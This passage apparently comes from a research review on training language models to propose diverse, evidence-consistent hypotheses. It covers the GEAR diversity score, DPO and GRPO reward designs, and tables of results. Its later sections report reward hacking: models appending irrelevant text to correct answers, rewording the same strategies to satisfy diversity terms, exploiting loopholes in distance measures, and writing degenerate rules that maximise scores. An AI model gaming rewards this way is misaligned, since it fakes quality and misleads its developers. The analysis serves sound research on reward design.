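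This is weaker evidence for diversity than it looks, partly because the score includes generalizability. When the starting set is empty, β is 0 and the increase in γ equals the generalizability, so the score measures only generalizability. A program that crashes on many inputs scores low and also tends to fail hidden cases, and this alone would push the ratio above 1.

He and colleagues also discarded every starting set that contained a hypothesis that passed the hidden cases. This kept the cases where differing from the starting set helps and dropped many where it doesn't. Suppose the starting set is "always 1" and the possible additions are digit reversal and division. Digit reversal scores higher because it makes more new predictions. If the hidden case is that 12 produces 21, "always 1" fails, so the comparison counts, and digit reversal wins. If the hidden case is that 12 produces 1,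 digit reversal fails and division passes, but "always 1" also passes, so the analysis drops the comparison.

The ratio does support the narrower claim that once every hypothesis on a list has failed, a new one that makes different predictions is more likely to succeed than one that makes similar predictions. This is useful to a scientist who has run out of explanations, but it is nearly true by definition.

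### Training on pairs of hypotheses

He and colleagues then used the scores to train three small models with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that shows a model two answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They built 839,522 pairs of three types:

- 159,981 pairs preferred a hypothesis that ran over one that didn't.
- 429,980 preferred a consistent hypothesis over an inconsistent one.
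- 249,561 preferred the consistent hypothesis with the higher GEAR score.

One version of the training used equal numbers of each type throughout. The other used a curriculum that favoured whichever type the model was learning fastest. After every 1,280 examples, the curriculum set each type's weight to 0.1 plus the recent drop in the model's error on that type, with that drop limited to between 0 and 0.03. Each type's share of the examples could therefore vary only between about 28% and 39%.

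On problems kept out of training, each model proposed three hypotheses. The last column shows how often at least one of them was correct by the benchmark's own standard:

| Model | Training | Consistent | β | γ | One of three correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.2% | 0 | 1.000 | 0.4% |
| | Fixed mixture | 1.4% | 0 | 1.000 | 4.9% |
| | Curriculum | 2.0% | 0.196 | 1.179 | 6.5% |
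| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 3.7% | 0.032 | 1.001 | 6.8% |
| | Fixed mixture | 4.2% | 0.044 | 1.046 | 7.7% |
| | Curriculum | 4.1% | 0.073 | 1.052 | 9.5% |
| NextCoder-7B | None | 1.3% | 0.140 | 1.081 | 5.5% |
| | Fixed mixture | 2.8% | 0.078 | 1.066 | 7.4% |
| | Curriculum | 3.0% | 0.182 | 1.151 | 9.2% |

The curriculum gave all three models their highest diversity and accuracy in this comparison. Llama, though, changed most in format. The share of its hypotheses that followed the instructions rose from 15% to 97%, but 98% of them still failed to fit the observations. β requires at least two consistent hypotheses for the same problem, so Llama's rise from 0 to 0.196 must come from very few problems. The untrained Llama had a β of 0.54 in the nine-model study and 0 here, which suggests that β is unstable when so few hypotheses are consistent.

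Training on each type of pair separately gave little evidence that the diversity pairs caused the gains. Llama's β stayed at 0 after training on GEAR scores alone, and NextCoder's highest β, 0.222, came from training on format alone, which doesn't compare predictions. Accuracy improved most with the consistency pairs, which raised the chance of a correct hypothesis among three from 6.8% to 8.6% for Qwen and from 5.5% to 8.0% for NextCoder. Training on GEAR scores alone left both models slightly less accurate than before. Diversity pairs may still help once a model can already produce consistent hypotheses, which is the idea behind the curriculum.

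Nobody supplied correct answers for this training, but the pairs included hypotheses from all nine models. Llama, Qwen and NextCoder may therefore have improved partly by imitating o1 and o4-mini.

GEAR also needs hypotheses that a computer can run. He and colleagues think it could be extended to hypotheses written in ordinary language by having a model work out what each one predicts, but those predictions would vary from one attempt to the next. The set of test questions would also have to be broad enough to expose the differences between hypotheses.

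### Rewarding better use of the evidence

In their survey of how language models infer explanations, Salimi and colleagues recommended reinforcement learning that rewards broader qualities of an explanation. Several of them then tried it. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, added two rewards to the usual one for a correct answer:

reward = (correctness + coverage + direction) / 3.

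Coverage is the share of observed details that the reasoning explains. Direction is 1 if the reasoning goes from evidence to explanation, 0 if it goes the other way and 0.5 if it is mixed. A separate language model scores both. A correct answer that explains two of three details, with mixed direction, earns (1 + 0.67 + 0.5)/3 ≈ 0.72.

In one example, Brad gazes into a fountain and then walks away whistling, and the model must choose whether he wished on a shooting star or with a penny. A model trained only for correctness chose the star and invented a reflection of it in the water. The model trained with all three rewards chose the penny, with the explanation that Brad was looking into the fountain.

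Across four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and 11 tasks outside the training data, the combined reward raised average accuracy by 7.4 points over the untrained models and by 2.7 points over training for correctness alone. It didn't pay for variety, but the reasoning of the one model they examined in detail became more varied anyway:

| Average count per piece of reasoning | Before training | Correctness only | All three rewards |
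|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring several distinct explanations | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.53 |
| Ruling out a rival | 0.79 | 0.97 | 1.29 |
| Noticing an error and changing course | 0.69 | 0.93 | 1.09 |

Rewarding only correctness slightly narrowed the range of explanations the model considered, while requiring the model to account for the evidence widened it. The requirement may have helped because a weak explanation leaves details unexplained, prompting the model to search for another.

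These counts cover alternatives the model considered before giving a single answer, so they don't show that it would list more rival explanations if asked. Another language model did the counting, and longer reasoning gives it more chances to find something to count. The researchers acknowledge that they used similar judgements to reward the model and to evaluate it, and they recommend checking the results with human raters.

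The direction reward is in tension with the purpose of having rival explanations. Its instructions treat it as a flaw to assume an explanation and then check whether it predicts the observations. But GEAR uses that check to decide whether a hypothesis is consistent, and Platt's strong inference requires working out what each rival predicts. A model trained too strongly to avoid the check might become worse at comparing rivals.

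### Gaming a diversity term

Salimi, Parnian and colleagues considered rewarding other signs of good reasoning, such as changes of approach and expressions of doubt, but decided that a model could produce these by staging mistakes or hedging. Diversity rewards have the same weakness, because being different is much easier than being correct on hard problems. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) therefore caps the diversity reward and gives it only for correct solutions.

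Paying only for correct answers doesn't solve the problem if the measure covers the whole text. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, rewarded differences in embedding on school mathematics problems. When their other reward checked only the final answer, the model learned to add irrelevant text after a correct solution. They switched to a reward model that scores the whole response. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) combines several defences:

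reward = quality + gate × diversity + penalties.

The gate gives credit for diversity only if the response reaches a quality threshold set for that prompt. The penalties target length, language and format. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that in automated safety testing, models satisfied diversity terms based on surface text by rewording the same few strategies.

Some measures have a mathematical loophole as well. A common diversity term rewards the average embedding distance between answers. If every embedding z has length 1 and there are n answers,

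average distance = n/(n − 1) · (1 − |average of z|²).

The term therefore depends only on the average embedding. If half the answers have the embedding v and the other half −v, the average is zero and the score is at its maximum, even though there are only two kinds of answer. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *ProteinZero*, use a penalty of this kind to train a protein-design model, and they note that it can miss a collapse onto a few opposed modes. They also prove that the penalty guarantees a minimum effective number of answers, but that minimum cannot exceed two.

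Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues use a determinant instead. They put the dot products of all pairs of embeddings in a matrix L, whose determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the embeddings span. Two near-copies make the shape almost flat. Because the logarithm of a determinant near zero is a huge negative number, they add the identity matrix I in training. With four answers, the measures compare as follows:

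| Four answers | Average distance | det(L + I) |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 5 |
| Two pairs of copies, at right angles | 0.67 | 9 |
| Two pairs of copies, opposite | 1.33 | 5 |
| All at right angles | 1 | 16 |

Average distance ranks two pairs of identical answers, with the pairs opposite each other, above four unrelated answers. The determinant ranks the unrelated answers higher, but it scores opposites the same as copies, so a rival explanation whose embedding was exactly the reverse of the first's would earn no credit. This may matter little in practice, because embeddings of real text are rarely exact opposites.

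In a small test, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a model to recommend a city to visit and sampled 100 answers. When trained on reward alone, the model tended to repeat one city. When average distance was added as a diversity term, two cities dominated. Using the determinant instead produced the most varied recommendations.

Where developers put the diversity term also matters. Wang, Fan and colleagues tried including embedding diversity in the reward and adding it to the training loss as a separate term. Before this training, 84.5% of the model's designs for short proteins passed computer tests of folding and stability. After it, 78.7% passed when diversity was part of the reward, and 90.1% passed when it was a separate term.

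Comparing predictions prevents a model from gaining by rewording, but the model can still score well with rules that explain nothing. For example, three rules for the number machine could all return 1 for 1, 10 and 100, while for every other number the first returns 2, the second 3 and the third 4. All three are consistent and make a prediction for every input. On any set of new inputs they have γ = 3 and β = 1, which are the highest possible scores for three rules and better than the scores of "always 1", digit reversal and division.

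GEAR can't screen out such rules because its score doesn't take simplicity into account. The risk was limited in He and colleagues' training, since DPO used a fixed collection of hypotheses that models had written before anyone rewarded them for diversity. A model trained directly on the score with reinforcement learning would have more opportunity to learn to write such rules. A prior that favours short programs would help, because a rule of this kind has to list every observation as an exception and so grows longer with each new one. However, the prior would also penalise complicated rival explanations.
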